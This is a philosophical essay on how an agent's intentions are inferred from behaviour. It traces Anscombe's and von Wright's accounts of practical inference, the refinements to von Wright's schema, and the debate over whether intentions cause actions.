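# Inferring an agent's intention from its behaviour

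## Explaining what someone does by what they want and believe

People usually explain what someone does by citing an aim and a belief about how to achieve it. For example, they might say that a woman is running because she wants to catch the bus and thinks it is about to leave. Philosophers of action ask what form such explanations take, what makes them true, and how anyone could check them, since her aim can't be seen in the way her running can. Hatziioannou (1997), in *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations*, quotes a small example from the philosopher Frederick Stoutland that raises all three questions.

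Someone watching a man move his arm near a window cannot tell whether he is doing anything intentionally, or what it would be. Then the watcher sees that he has a glass cutter and thinks of an explanation. The man intends to get into the house and believes that he cannot get in unless he cuts a hole in the window, so he is cutting one. This explanation gives the watcher a reason for the movements and also a way to describe them as cutting a hole, when before the watcher could describe them only as an arm moving near a pane of glass.

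Most of the time, we can see what people are doing, such as opening a door or handing something to someone, without having to infer their purpose. When we cannot tell just by looking, we consider a possible purpose and check whether it fits the behaviour. Even a good fit does not settle the matter. Someone holding a glass cutter at a window may be a burglar, but a glazier who had come to replace the pane would be holding one too.

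The watcher's reasoning has a form that philosophers call a practical inference (the older name is "practical syllogism"). Its premises are that an agent has a certain aim and believes that achieving it requires doing a certain thing. Its conclusion is that the agent does that thing, or sets out to do it.

### What an intention is

Intending to do something means being committed to doing it, which merely wanting to do it does not require. Someone may want to go to the pub far more than to the gym and still intend to go to the gym. People also intend only what they think they can do something about, so someone may want sunshine tomorrow but cannot intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) therefore distinguishes an intention from a person's strongest desire, and credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with stressing commitment.

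Goals are more widespread than intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a spider moving its legs to get across a table and a person's fingers idly working to let go of a sweet wrapper without the person noticing. It contrasts these with cases in which an agent adopts a goal after weighing up the options, and is aware both of acting and of what the action is for. The border is not sharp. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, unlike a spreading fire, and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book shaped most later work on intention, was willing to speak of intention in animals.

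Predictions are harder to separate from intentions, because the same words can express either. Speaks (2004) gives the example "I am going to fail this exam" in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. Asked why, one student answers that he has failed every other exam in the course. That is evidence that he will fail this one too, so he was making a prediction. Another answers that she wants to annoy her parents. This explains what she finds attractive about failing but, at least on its face, is not evidence that she will fail, so she was expressing an intention.

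Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates a related difference, between expressing an intention and making a prediction, with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would hardly correct it. If the detective's record has butter on it, the mistake is in the record. An expression of intention is like the shopping list in this respect, and a prediction is like the detective's record, except that the detective writes after the event.

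The word "intention" itself turns up in three settings. The man at the window may have decided on Monday to break in on Friday, and then all week he has an intention for the future. On Friday he cuts the glass intentionally. And he cuts it with the further intention of getting into the house. These are not three senses of one word, as "bank" has two, and Anscombe thought that the temptation to say so only showed how poorly we understand the concept. But they can come apart:

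- A person may intend to write a book review and not yet have opened the book. There is an intention for the future here and, as yet, no action of any kind.
- A person may do something intentionally "for no particular reason", and then there is no further intention with which he does it.
- A person making coffee fills the kettle, puts it on the heat and takes it off again, all of it intentionally, though it would be odd to say that he had intended each of these things. Hatziioannou uses this example to explain why the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright kept "doing intentionally" apart from "intending to do".

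Philosophers disagree about intentions that have not yet been acted on, such as the intention to write a book review. Donald Davidson at first held that to give the intention with which someone acts is only to redescribe the action in terms of a want and a belief. He later accepted that a person can intend to do something without having taken any step towards it, and most philosophers since have followed him in regarding intention as a state of mind that exists before the action and explains it. A minority, following Anscombe, reply that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if only slightly. In support of this view, we say "he is visiting the zoo next Thursday" of someone who is still sitting at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against it the case of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turning. It is hard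 to see how he could be on the way to doing what has become impossible, yet he plainly still intends it. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to check an intention, because a separate state of mind has to be inferred from behaviour, whereas on the minority view someone who watches the behaviour is already watching the intention.

### One movement, many descriptions

An act is intentional under a description, meaning that it may be intentional when we describe it one way and not when we describe it another. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a lot of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with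 the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father.

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" asks for the agent's reason for acting. Suppose someone is asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" and answers "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." This answer gives a cause of the accident but not a reason for acting. Answering "Why did you kill him?" with "He killed my father" does give a reason, even though it also refers to something in the past. Other answers show that the question doesn't apply, most importantly "I didn't know I was doing that".

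Her main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house where a group of party chiefs live with their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until it is too late for a cure. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and about his own calculation that better rulers will take over once the chiefs are dead. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, and his nerve fibres generate certain substances. The shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm.

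In a sense, the man is doing all of these things. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay with extracts from the book, applies the "Why?" question to several of the descriptions. If asked why he is poisoning the people in the house, the man can reply that he wants good men in power, so the poisoning is intentional. He isn't tapping out that rhythm intentionally, because when asked why he is doing it, he replies that he didn't realise he was.

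The descriptions that pass the test also have an order. He is moving his arm because he is working the pump, he is working the pump because he is replenishing the water supply, and he is replenishing the water supply because he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each description gives the intention with which he does the one before it, and the last gives an intention with which he does all the others. Anscombe took this to be one action with four descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that the order belongs to what is happening at the pump, and is not something the man's thoughts add to bare movements.

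Anscombe had a practical motive for insisting on this. In 1956 she had opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One defence of Truman was that he had merely signed a piece of paper. On her account, by signing it he had killed people in two cities as a means to Japan's surrender.

The pump case becomes much harder if the man knows about the poison but has no interest in who governs. He says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." On Anscombe's view, a man who gives this answer does not poison the household intentionally. Other philosophers, including Bratman and Gilbert Harman, judge that a man who is paid to pump and keeps pumping once he knows does poison the household intentionally, although he does not intend to. Whether or not the poisoning counts as intentional, the willing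 assassin and the indifferent employee have different intentions, even though they move their arms in the same way, use the same pump and know the same thing about the poison. One obvious way to tell them apart is to ask them, but Anscombe herself questioned whether a man can determine his intentions just by declaring what they are.

Von Wright drew a similar distinction, but between changes in the world. The result of an act is the change that must occur for the agent to have done that act. A consequence is a further effect of that change. Hatziioannou explains the two with a brick thrown towards the window of a house where someone is asleep. If the thrower intends to break the window, the result of the act is the window's breaking. If the brick misses, he has not broken a window, only thrown a brick or tried to break a window. If the window breaks and the sleeper wakes or a glazier earns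 some money, those are consequences. If he intends only to send a brick through the air, the brick's flight is the result and the window's breaking is a consequence. If he wants to wake the sleeper, the waking is the result, and the flight and the breakage are earlier events that led to it.

The arm, the brick and the glass behave identically in all three versions. An observer with a perfect film of the event would know every change that took place and still not know which of them was the result, because that depends on what the thrower intended. (Von Wright would add that these are three different actions, since he took an action to be an agent's bringing about of some particular change. Anscombe would count one action under three descriptions. The observer is in the same difficulty on either count.)

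### From Aristotle to von Wright

The idea that reasoning can end in an action, and not only in a belief, goes back to Aristotle. Practical reasoning, as he described it, starts from something a person wants, passes through a possible way of getting it, and ends in the person doing that. Anscombe revived the idea in the second half of *Intention*, and complained that modern readers had mistaken practical reasoning for a proof of what one ought to do. She also warned against taking it as a record of what goes through anyone's mind. People working a pump don't recite premises, and a practical inference written out in full looks absurd. She thought it describes the same order that asking "Why?" had already revealed in the pump example.

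Von Wright put the form to a different use in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), proposing it as the standard form of explanation in history and the social sciences. In his third-person version, an agent intends to bring something about, considers that he cannot do so unless he does a certain thing, and therefore sets himself to do it. The full wording also includes clauses about time and hindrance. We can use the pattern to predict an action from the agent's aim and belief, or to explain the action by working back to them.

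A rival account came from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who had argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with the particular conditions that held at the time. For example, we can explain why a pipe burst overnight by citing the conditions (it was full of water and tightly sealed, and the temperature fell well below zero) and the law that water expands when it freezes. Philosophers came to call this the covering-law model, a label that Hempel mentions in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* for the strictly deductive version. Hempel held that the model also applied to human action. Hatziioannou sets out the pattern: the agent was in a situation of a certain type, where the situation includes his wants and beliefs; he was a rational agent; any rational agent in a situation of that type will do a certain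 thing; therefore he did it. The explanation depends on the general statement about rational agents, which Hempel took to be an empirical law.

William Dray, a philosopher of history, objected that historians neither state such laws nor need them. He argued that any law drawn from a good historical explanation would be either empty or so detailed that it covered little more than the case at hand, and that either way it would add nothing to the agent's reasons. Hempel made the strong reply that Dray's kind of explanation shows that the action was reasonable for the agent, but not why the agent did it, since people often fail to do what they have good reason to do.

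Von Wright's pattern seems to be an attempt to keep the tight fit between premises and conclusion that Hempel demanded, without a law to supply it. According to Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, von Wright assumed that an intention could cause an action only if a general law connected the two. He found no such law in the premises of a practical inference or hidden behind them, so he concluded that the connection was one of meaning rather than cause. He distinguished two traditions, a Galilean one that explains by mechanism and an Aristotelian one that explains by purpose, and placed the study of human beings in the second.

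Part of this case is now outdated. Raatikainen points out that philosophers of science have since given up the covering-law model, even for the natural sciences. A falling barometer is regularly followed by a storm but does not cause it, and biologists and doctors routinely give causal explanations though they have hardly any strict laws. So the lack of a law connecting intentions with actions no longer shows that intentions are not causes.

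Hempel's requirement that there be good evidence for the premises of an explanation has outlasted his model. The requirement is easy to meet for the burst pipe, because a thermometer reading is evidence independent of the burst. For the man at the window, the premises concern his intentions and beliefs, and the watcher's evidence for these is mostly the behaviour that needs explaining. Anscombe thought philosophers had gone wrong by looking first for intentions in the mind and only last at what a person physically does, and she wanted to reverse the order. Speaks answers that this may confuse how we learn about something with what it is, since physicists learn about electrons from blips on an instrument without inferring that electrons are made of blips.

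What evidence would show that an agent has a given intention? Does it come from the agent's aims and beliefs, or from the act they are supposed to explain?

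## The form of a practical inference

Looking for evidence of an intention requires knowing what the premises and the conclusion claim, and von Wright rewrote both more than once. An early version is in *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). A man who wants to make an empty hut habitable reasons to himself: you want the hut to be habitable; unless you heat it, it won't be; so you must heat it. The first premise is about what he wants, and the second is about the conditions in which human beings can live. Von Wright called the "must" in the conclusion a practical necessity, not an order, and held that the want and the natural fact together impose it on the man.

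This version is not much use for explaining what somebody did. The man can accept that he must heat the hut and still not do it. The second line also states a fact, whereas people act on what they believe. If the man wrongly believes the hut will be too cold without a fire, he will light the stove. In *On the Idea of Practical Inference*, Weinberger (1998) quotes a related point that von Wright made in 1972: someone who reasons from a false belief about the means will also believe the conclusion, and for him the inference holds.

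By then von Wright, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), had moved the whole pattern into the third person and put the agent's belief where the fact had been:

- A intends to bring about p.
- A believes that he cannot bring about p unless he does q.
- Therefore A sets himself to do q.

Raatikainen stops at these three lines because the refinements do not affect his argument. They matter for checking an agent's intention, however, because each covers a case in which the premises are true but the agent does not perform the act.

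The words "sets himself to" already make one repair. If the conclusion read "A does q", it could be false while both premises were true. The man in the hut may intend to make it habitable and think that heating it is necessary, yet fail to heat it because the wood is damp and he never gets the stove going. Setting oneself to do something, as von Wright used the phrase, requires only that the behaviour has begun.

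Von Wright makes another repair through his use of the word "intends". On his usage, an agent who intends p already believes that he knows how to bring p about. Suppose a man with a gun sees a wild goose overhead and would like to shoot it, but has no cartridges left. To hit the goose he would have to aim at it. He probably won't bother, and if he does, von Wright says, the aiming is a symbolic gesture and not a step towards shooting anything. On von Wright's usage, the man does not now intend to shoot the goose. Von Wright admits that he is stipulating this usage and that not everyone always uses the word this way. The second premise is still needed, because the intention guarantees only that the agent has some view of what p requires, and that view may be mistaken or even superstitious.

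### Time, forgetting and prevention

The three lines of the schema do not specify times, but most intentions are about the future. Von Wright's example is a journey from Helsinki to Copenhagen at the weekend. Suppose that on Monday a traveller intends to go and knows that she cannot go unless she books a seat by Thursday. It would not be odd for her to do nothing about booking on Monday. The schema therefore needs a time for the journey and an earlier time for the booking.

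Even with the times added, the inference fails if the agent changes her mind. On Wednesday she may decide to stay at home, or come to think that she can buy a ticket at the airport. Monday's premises were then true, but she has not booked by the end of Thursday. Von Wright therefore required both the intention and the belief to last "from now on", by which he meant the whole time from the present to the deadline.

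She may also be wrong about what day it is. If she thinks on Thursday that it is still Wednesday, she will miss the deadline without changing her aim or her belief about what it requires. The conclusion therefore has to be that she sets herself to book no later than when she thinks Thursday has come.

But she may never have that thought, because she is absorbed in her work and loses track of the week. Von Wright denied that she must then have given up her intention, or even forgotten it. If someone had asked her on any of those days whether she was going to book in time, she would have said yes, and a person can have an intention all week without thinking about it the whole time. This case needs an exception for forgetting about the time.

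The last exception is for being prevented. The traveller might break a leg, go to prison, have a stroke or die. Usually she learns of the obstacle beforehand and changes her plans, so the premises no longer hold and the inference, in von Wright's word, "dissolves". The exception is for an obstacle that arises at the moment of acting, or that arose earlier without her noticing. It is hardly needed when the telephone line is dead, since she would already have set herself to book and failed. Von Wright did not count threats as prevention, however violent, because someone who holds back under threat is refraining intentionally, though he granted that the line is hard to draw when people freeze in panic.

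The finished schema, slightly reworded, runs:

- From now until time t′, A intends to bring about p at the later time t.
- Throughout that period, A believes that p will be out of reach unless he does q by t′.
- Therefore, by the moment at which he thinks t′ has come, A sets himself to do q, unless he forgets about the time or is prevented.

In *Von Wright e o Silogismo Prático como Método de Compreensão da Ação*, Maranhão (2006) moves the two exceptions out of the conclusion and into a third premise, that A does not forget the time and nothing prevents him from acting. This seems more transparent, since anyone who draws the conclusion must establish those two things as well. Some critics have asked for further conditions, such as that the agent knows how to do q. Hatziioannou thinks that von Wright's wording already covers most of them, because an agent who intends p believes that she can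 do what p requires.

### Explaining, understanding and predicting

To explain an act, we start with the conclusion and look for the premises. Von Wright called the practical inference an explanation by purpose "turned upside down". Suppose someone presses a button and a window opens. If we ask why he did it, the answer might be "to cool the room". This gives only the first premise. We supply the second by assuming he believed that opening the window would help. If the air outside turns out to be warmer than the air in the room, he was wrong about the window, but we still know why he pressed the button.

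Using the schema to infer an agent's aims and beliefs from an act is riskier than using it to derive the one act that follows from given premises, because many different aims and beliefs would have led to the same act.

In the button case we already know what the man is doing and want to know his further purpose. In other cases we don't even know whether there is an act to explain. In an example of Maranhão's, a detective finds a man dead beneath the open window of his apartment. The fall killed him, but he may have slipped, jumped or been thrown out. The fall was his act only if he jumped. The detective finds a note in which the man writes that his wife has left him, and concludes that he meant to end his life. If the note turns out to be a forgery, and the man had recently witnessed a murder, the fall may well not have been his act. The detective uses the inference to decide what happened,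 without starting from an agreed description of an act. Von Wright's abstract for *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972) treats this use as central. It describes the pattern, where it is logically conclusive, as a schema for understanding behaviour in the light of assumed intentions and beliefs, and adds that it can also serve to explain and predict.

The third use is prediction. A friend who knows on Monday what the traveller intends, and what she thinks it requires, can predict that she will book by Thursday. Hatziioannou remarks that such predictions are more or less reliable depending on the agent and the circumstances, and the added clauses show where they can go wrong. On Monday the friend cannot know that the traveller will still want to go on Wednesday, or that she won't have a stroke. On Friday, when the friend is explaining a booking, those uncertainties are gone. Von Wright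 came to treat the two directions differently. According to Maranhão, he allowed someone looking ahead to conclude only that the agent must do q, which is the "must" of the man in the hut, and he held that the argument is conclusive only once the act is already there. (Whether the premises could ever guarantee an act that has not yet happened is a harder question, and von Wright's answer to it turns on a man who fails to pull a trigger.)

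### Means that are enough but not needed

The second premise is about what the agent thinks is necessary. But people often do something they think will be enough for their purpose while knowing that something else would also have worked. Anscombe and other critics objected that the schema does not cover such cases.

Von Wright had drawn the distinction himself in 1963. A productive means is an act that brings the end about, as opening a window cools a room, though there may be other ways to cool it. A necessary means is an act without which the end won't come about, as when someone has to climb a ladder to fetch a book from the top shelf. Climbing the ladder isn't enough to fetch the book. Each kind of means has a counterpart of the other kind. If opening the window is a productive means to cooling the room, then keeping it shut is a necessary means to stopping the temperature from sinking.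 An act can also be both productive and necessary. If the windows are closed, adjusting the radiator may be the only way to change the temperature.

On von Wright's account, if the agent can think of only one thing that would be enough to achieve his aim, he thinks it necessary, and the schema applies as it stands. If he can think of two, q and r, he thinks it necessary to do one or the other, and the conclusion is that he sets himself to do q or r. Suppose he does q. He may have had a good reason for choosing it, for instance that q was cheaper and he wanted to spend as little as possible. Adding that further aim makes q necessary again. If no further aim decided the choice, von Wright held, the explanation of his doing q remains incomplete.

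Suppose a woman is walking to a station on the far side of a square. The two ways round are equally long, pleasant and familiar to her, and she goes left. Her aim and beliefs imply that she goes left or right, but not which. Adding that she wants to arrive as soon as possible, or that she dislikes traffic, does not explain her choice, since the two ways do not differ in these respects. On von Wright's account, we can give a complete explanation of why she is walking round the square, but not of why she goes left.

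That seems to be the right result. "To catch her train" is a good answer to the question of what she is doing on that pavement, and von Wright agreed that such answers can be fully satisfactory. It does not explain why she went left instead of right, and if she had no preference, there is no further aim to discover. She had to choose, and how she chose was a matter of chance. Some fact about her, such as a habit of turning left, may still account for the choice. Von Wright did not deny that habits and dispositions affect behaviour, but her habit would not be a further aim of her action.

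Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, goes further, holding that people do not normally deduce their choices from the information they have. Someone who likes easy means may reasonably pick the easier one, but his choice does not follow from a premise about the end and a premise comparing the means. It would follow if we added a general premise about which means are preferable, but Aune calls that artificial. This criticism is fair for the woman in the square, but less fair for someone who takes the cheap train when there is an expensive one, since he may well have wanted to save money. We could find out by seeing what he does when the prices change. An investigator who wants a complete explanation risks inventing an aim to complete it, for example by supposing that the woman likes to be on the left side of squares.

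Von Wright's treatment of risk raises the same worry. People often do things that they think are likely to help but neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who boils her drinking water does not think that she would certainly fall ill otherwise. Von Wright suggested treating avoiding the risk as a second aim, for which the precaution is necessary. This works, but rather too easily, because almost any act becomes necessary if we describe the aim narrowly enough, and an aim described to fit one act does little to help us predict the next. Aune thinks that decisions under uncertainty need a theory of probability, which neither Aristotle's account of deliberation nor a three-line deduction supplies.

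### Anscombe's objection to the first premise

Anscombe also objected to the first line of the schema. She wrote her essay on the subject in 1974, and it appeared as "Von Wright on Practical Inference" in *Georg Henrik Von Wright* (1989) and was later reprinted as "Practical Inference". As Small (2022) explains in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, she had held since *Intention* that a person's wanting something is not one of the premises from which that person reasons. She thought it was a mistake, for example, to write "I want a Jersey cow" as the first line of a farmer's reasoning, which is only "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there".

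Anscombe still thought that the want has to be specified. Unless we know what the farmer wants, we cannot tell what ought to follow from the fact about Hereford, and a farmer who was trying to ruin the farm might treat the same fact as a reason to stay away. But she argued that the want has a different role from the premises, using a case in which someone's want is a premise. A woman wants to kill her parents, and because she wants this she goes to see a psychiatrist. Her desire to kill them is one of the facts she takes into account, and she acts on that fact because of another desire, to be rid of the trouble. A desire that someone treats only as a fact about herself could lead her to do almost anything, depending on what else she wants. So putting "I want" at the start of an argument cannot be what turns it into reasoning towards an action.

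In her essay, she also attacked the idea that practical reasoning works by a kind of logical compulsion. She argued that logic cannot force people to take the means they think necessary to their ends, just as it cannot force them to believe what follows from their beliefs.

In his reply, von Wright conceded that "practical inference" was a misnomer. Hatziioannou reports that von Wright meant the schema to show how the concepts of intention, belief and action are connected, not to describe how people deliberate.

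This reply looks sufficient for the 1971 version. The farmer reasons from the cows at Hereford, while someone watching the farmer, who may have no interest in cows, reasons from the fact that the farmer wants one. For the watcher that is a fact like any other, just as the woman's murderous wish was a fact for her when she made the appointment. The same goes for compulsion, since von Wright can ask, without supposing that anything compels the farmer, whether a watcher may accept the premises and deny the conclusion. But the reply does not work for the 1963 version, because there the man in the hut is deliberating, and "you want" is the first thing he says to himself.

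Anscombe's point also matters to anyone who collects people's reasons. If a watcher asks the farmer why she is driving to Hereford, she will probably answer that Hereford has good Jersey cows. The watcher then knows what she believes but still has to guess her aim, because someone going there to steal a cow could truthfully give the same answer.

### What the schema leaves out

Even in its final form, the schema contains only one aim and one act. The traveller who intends to go to Copenhagen may also intend to save money, finish a report and avoid her cousin, who lives there. We can't infer from the premises which of these aims she will act on. In a passage of the 1972 paper that Weinberger quotes, von Wright allowed that someone who sees what he would have to do, and feels a strong aversion to it, may give up the original aim. But then any weighing of aims either happens before the first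 premise becomes true or ends by making it false, and only the outcome appears in the schema. To predict what the traveller will do, an observer needs to know how much she wants each thing, but intention has no degrees in the schema.

The schema also has no place for side effects. In another version of von Wright's window example, the man who presses the button lets in cold air that makes somebody in the room shiver. He foresaw the shivering, but he neither aimed at it nor thought it necessary for cooling the room, so it appears in neither premise and no practical inference ends in his making that person shiver. Von Wright was unsure what to say about such cases. The man did not make the other person shiver unintentionally, since he knew it would happen and was acting intentionally, yet it sounds wrong to say without reservation that he did it intentionally. Von Wright doubted that there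 are clear criteria. He suspected that our hesitation is moral, and that we count the shivering among the things the man did intentionally if we can blame him for it. So an investigator who has correctly reconstructed the man's practical inference may still not know everything the man is answerable for.

Finally, the schema makes no exception for weakness of will. The traveller may know that it is Thursday, have the telephone in front of her, still intend to go, and not book. Von Wright could not simply add "unless her will fails", because if every unexplained failure to act counted as an exception, the conclusion would rule nothing out. Without that exception, anyone who accepts the schema has to say that she had changed her mind or had never quite intended to go. That may be true, but the observer's main evidence for it is that she did not book, which is what the statement about her intention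 was supposed to explain.

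## Whether an intention is confirmed by the premises or by the conclusion

Someone watching the traveller who fails to book a seat can end up reasoning in a circle. He looks at what she did to find out whether she still intended to go, but he cannot tell whether she forgot or held back on purpose until he knows what she intended. Von Wright thought this circularity arises with every intentional act, including those that succeed, and in *Explanation and Understanding* he used it to argue for a view of how intentions and actions are related.

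He starts from the fact that the premises and the conclusion of a practical inference are ordinary empirical statements. Logic does not guarantee that a man intends to air a room, or that he opens a window. So it must be possible to verify each statement by observation, or at least to find evidence for or against it. Can we verify the premises without also verifying the conclusion, or the conclusion without the premises? Von Wright's answer to both questions is no, and he took this to count against the view that intentions cause actions. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, lays out the reasoning roughly as follows:

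- If one event causes another, the two are logically independent, meaning that either could conceivably have happened without the other. (Von Wright takes this from Hume.)
- If two events are logically independent, we can verify that one happened without verifying that the other did.
- We cannot verify an act without verifying an intention, or an intention without verifying an act.
- So an intention and the act it explains are not logically independent, and the intention does not cause the act.

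"Can" here means "can in principle". Hatziioannou stresses that the argument is not about the limits of our knowledge, so it doesn't matter that nobody will ever find out what a long-dead burglar intended. The third step needs the most argument, and von Wright argues for its two halves separately.

### From the act back to the aim

Suppose we want to verify that a man opened a door. We can see that the door is open and work out that a movement of his body opened it. But he may have stumbled against it, or someone may have pushed him into it, in which case he did not open it in the sense that matters to a practical inference.

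Von Wright describes a case in which even the timing is right. A man walks up to a closed door, and just as he is about to open it, it swings open because he has broken a beam of light that triggers a mechanism. If he knew about the beam, he opened the door by breaking it. If he didn't know, he did not open the door, even though his movement caused it to open. An observer who knew only how he walked and how the door moved could not tell which had happened.

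To verify that the man opened the door, then, we need to find an aim and a belief that make the movement his act. Perhaps he wanted to let a visitor out and thought he had to open the door to do so. Von Wright says that the burden of verification shifts from the conclusion to the premises. Before we can accept the conclusion that the man opened the door, we need evidence that he was aiming at something in moving as he did.

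The shift is easier to see when an act fails. If the door is stuck, we can't start from an open door and have only the man's movements. He may move exactly as people usually do when they open doors and still be an actor rehearsing a scene. An agent's movements may also look nothing like the usual ones for what he intends. Von Wright imagines a visitor who makes strange movements in front of a door because his arms are paralysed and he is trying to press the bell with his foot. If something prevents the agent before he begins, or he loses track of the time, there may be no movements at all. Our only evidence that he would otherwise have acted is then our evidence that he intended to.

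Von Wright tried to avoid the shift by describing the conclusion without mentioning any aim. His example was a man who presses a button to ring a bell. "His finger pressed the button" does not follow from the man's aim and belief, since he might have used another finger or his elbow. "His body moved in a way that made the button go in" would include a man whose breath happened to press a very sensitive button. "His body moved in a way that amounted to pressing the button" does fit, but it is only a longer way of saying that he pressed it. So anyone who checks the conclusion must already have decided which movements count as the act.

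Hatziioannou takes von Wright to require a further aim behind every act, such as letting the visitor out. This seems stronger than von Wright needs, and von Wright himself discusses an exception. Someone who has often seen other people press a button but doesn't know what it is for may press it just to try. He has no further purpose, and no belief about means is involved. Von Wright says that we can then give only a "mutilated" inference, from the person's intending to press the button to his pressing it. We have to verify only that he meant to press it and wasn't, say, scratching his elbow against the wall.

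A more obvious objection is that we usually just see people open doors without verifying anything of the kind, as von Wright agreed. Hatziioannou answers on his behalf that we can do this only because we already know many purposes for which people open doors, and assume without thinking that the man has one of them. If someone asked us why we thought he had opened the door and not fallen against it, we would have to mention a purpose he might have had.

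This is a fair answer about what justifies us in attributing an intention, though it hardly describes what happens when we watch someone act. We also need much less evidence to verify that an act was intentional than to verify a particular intention offered to explain it. Someone who sees a stranger open the door of a bakery and walk in can be sure that he opened it on purpose, without knowing whether he wants bread or shelter from the rain.

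### From the aim back to other acts

Now suppose we start with the premises. In Hatziioannou's example, a man says he is going to the theatre tomorrow evening, then books a seat for a film showing at the same time. This gives us reason to doubt either that he intends to go to the theatre or that he knows when the play begins. In von Wright's more drastic example, a person who intends to visit an aunt tomorrow afternoon will not take a plane to Beijing in the morning. If he does, he has changed his mind, has misunderstood what the visit requires, or is on the plane against his will. An intention for the future may not lead to any action for a long time, but in the meantime the agent will not knowingly do what he thinks would make it impossible to fulfil, and we can check whether he does.

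This test of the premises relies on a second practical inference as well as observation, because we have to infer what the man meant to do when he booked the seat. He may have booked the film for his sister, clicked on the wrong date, or thought he was booking a matinee. The booking counts against his going to the theatre only if he meant to see the film himself and knew when it was on.

Von Wright thought this was true of every kind of evidence we might use. Imagine a man in a river, shouting for help as loudly as he can. We would normally say we *know* that he wants to get out, and that he thinks nobody will save him unless somebody hears him. We have never met him, but we know roughly how people like him grew up, what experience they have of deep water, and how they behave in danger. If we had met him, we could add what we know about his character and habits.

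All of this is good evidence, but it is provisional, since the man may be safe and only pretending. It also relies on earlier cases in which people who shouted from rivers wanted rescuing, and somebody had to establish that about them too. So von Wright says it would be circular to use generalisations about people's habits as the criterion for whether a particular person has a particular intention.

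Doctors also rely on past cases when they diagnose a disease from a rash, and this is generally accepted. But they can check the diagnosis with a laboratory test that does not depend on what rashes usually indicate. There is no obvious equivalent test for intentions. A brain scan would not work, at least at first, because researchers could find out which pattern of activity goes with intending to visit the theatre only by scanning people whose intentions they had established in some other way.

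We could shout back and ask the man, but his answer would be another act done with some aim. If he were pretending to drown, he would presumably say he was drowning.

Von Wright suggested that the intentionality of behaviour is its place in a story about the agent, although he warned that this way of speaking could also mislead. On this view, behaviour becomes intentional when the agent or somebody else sees it in a setting of aims and beliefs. The cinema booking belongs in one story if the man no longer likes the theatre and in another if tomorrow is his sister's birthday. Von Wright concluded that people are wrong to look for an intention in a mental event behind the behaviour, or in some part of the behaviour, such as the movement of a finger towards a bell.

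He compared intentional behaviour with the use of language. We can mean something by a word only because we belong to a community that uses it, and we can ring a doorbell only in a community that has doorbells. Someone who had never seen a doorbell would see a visitor put a finger to the wall and wait, and would need to learn something about how people live in houses before being able to explain what the visitor was doing.

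To verify an act, we have to verify some aim and belief that make it intentional, and to verify an aim and a belief, we have to pick out some behaviour as intentional. Von Wright said that the truth of the logical connection argument consists in this mutual dependence. That argument holds that logic ties intentions and acts too closely for one to cause the other.

### Whether the dependence is logical

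Even if we could never verify an intention and an act separately, it would not follow that they are logically connected. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that two statements in a scientific theory may be logically independent even though nobody can verify either without relying on the other. In Newton's physics, for example, we need to know a body's mass to work out the force on it from its acceleration, and we need to know the force to work out the mass. Yet a body's mass does not logically determine what forces act on it. J. L. Mackie made a similar point about intentions in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), arguing that problems with verifying two things separately cannot show that they could not exist separately.

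Cam has a more technical argument against the same step. A particle that moves along a line passes through too many points to put in a list, even an infinite one, but the phrases of a language can all go in such a list. We always verify an event under some description, so there must be events in the particle's journey that nobody could verify individually, although they are causes and effects like any others. Von Wright could reply that he was only talking about events we can describe, which would still include intentions and acts. Tuomela's objection is harder to answer because it concerns things that we can describe.

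Tuomela also accused von Wright of arguing in a circle, as did the American philosopher Rex Martin. The theatre example illustrates their charge. Suppose that two days before the play the man has bought a ticket, found a babysitter and arranged to meet a friend in the foyer. If this is enough to verify that he intends to go, then we have verified the intention while the act is still in the future, and the third step of the argument is false. If nothing except his going would be enough, the only plausible reason is that a person who really intends to go, and whom nothing prevents, is logically bound to go. But that is the connection the argument was supposed to prove.

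Hatziioannou accepts this criticism, and it seems right. It also shows that the word "verify" is ambiguous. If verifying a statement means finding good evidence for it, we can often verify an intention without waiting for the act. If it means proving the statement beyond all doubt, no amount of information about tickets and babysitters will verify an intention, but neither will the man's arrival at the theatre, since he may have come only to apologise to his friend.

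Von Wright did not claim that an unhindered agent must do what he intends, because he thought he could imagine an unhindered would-be assassin who does not. Schumann, in *Von Wright’s theory of action and the “Logical Connection Argument”*, does claim it, because we would take back our statement about the agent's intention if he had every opportunity and still did nothing. Even if Schumann is right about how we use the word "intention", the argument from verification still fails, because it would have to assume his claim.

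There is another gap in the argument, between intentions in general and the particular intention proposed as an explanation. Suppose someone says that the man opened the door to let a visitor out, but we find that he opened it to let a different visitor in. By verifying an aim and a belief, as von Wright requires, we have verified that he opened the door, but we have not verified the aim in the proposed explanation. Cam presses this point, and von Wright allows for it in his summary, where he says that the premises we verify need not be the ones under discussion.

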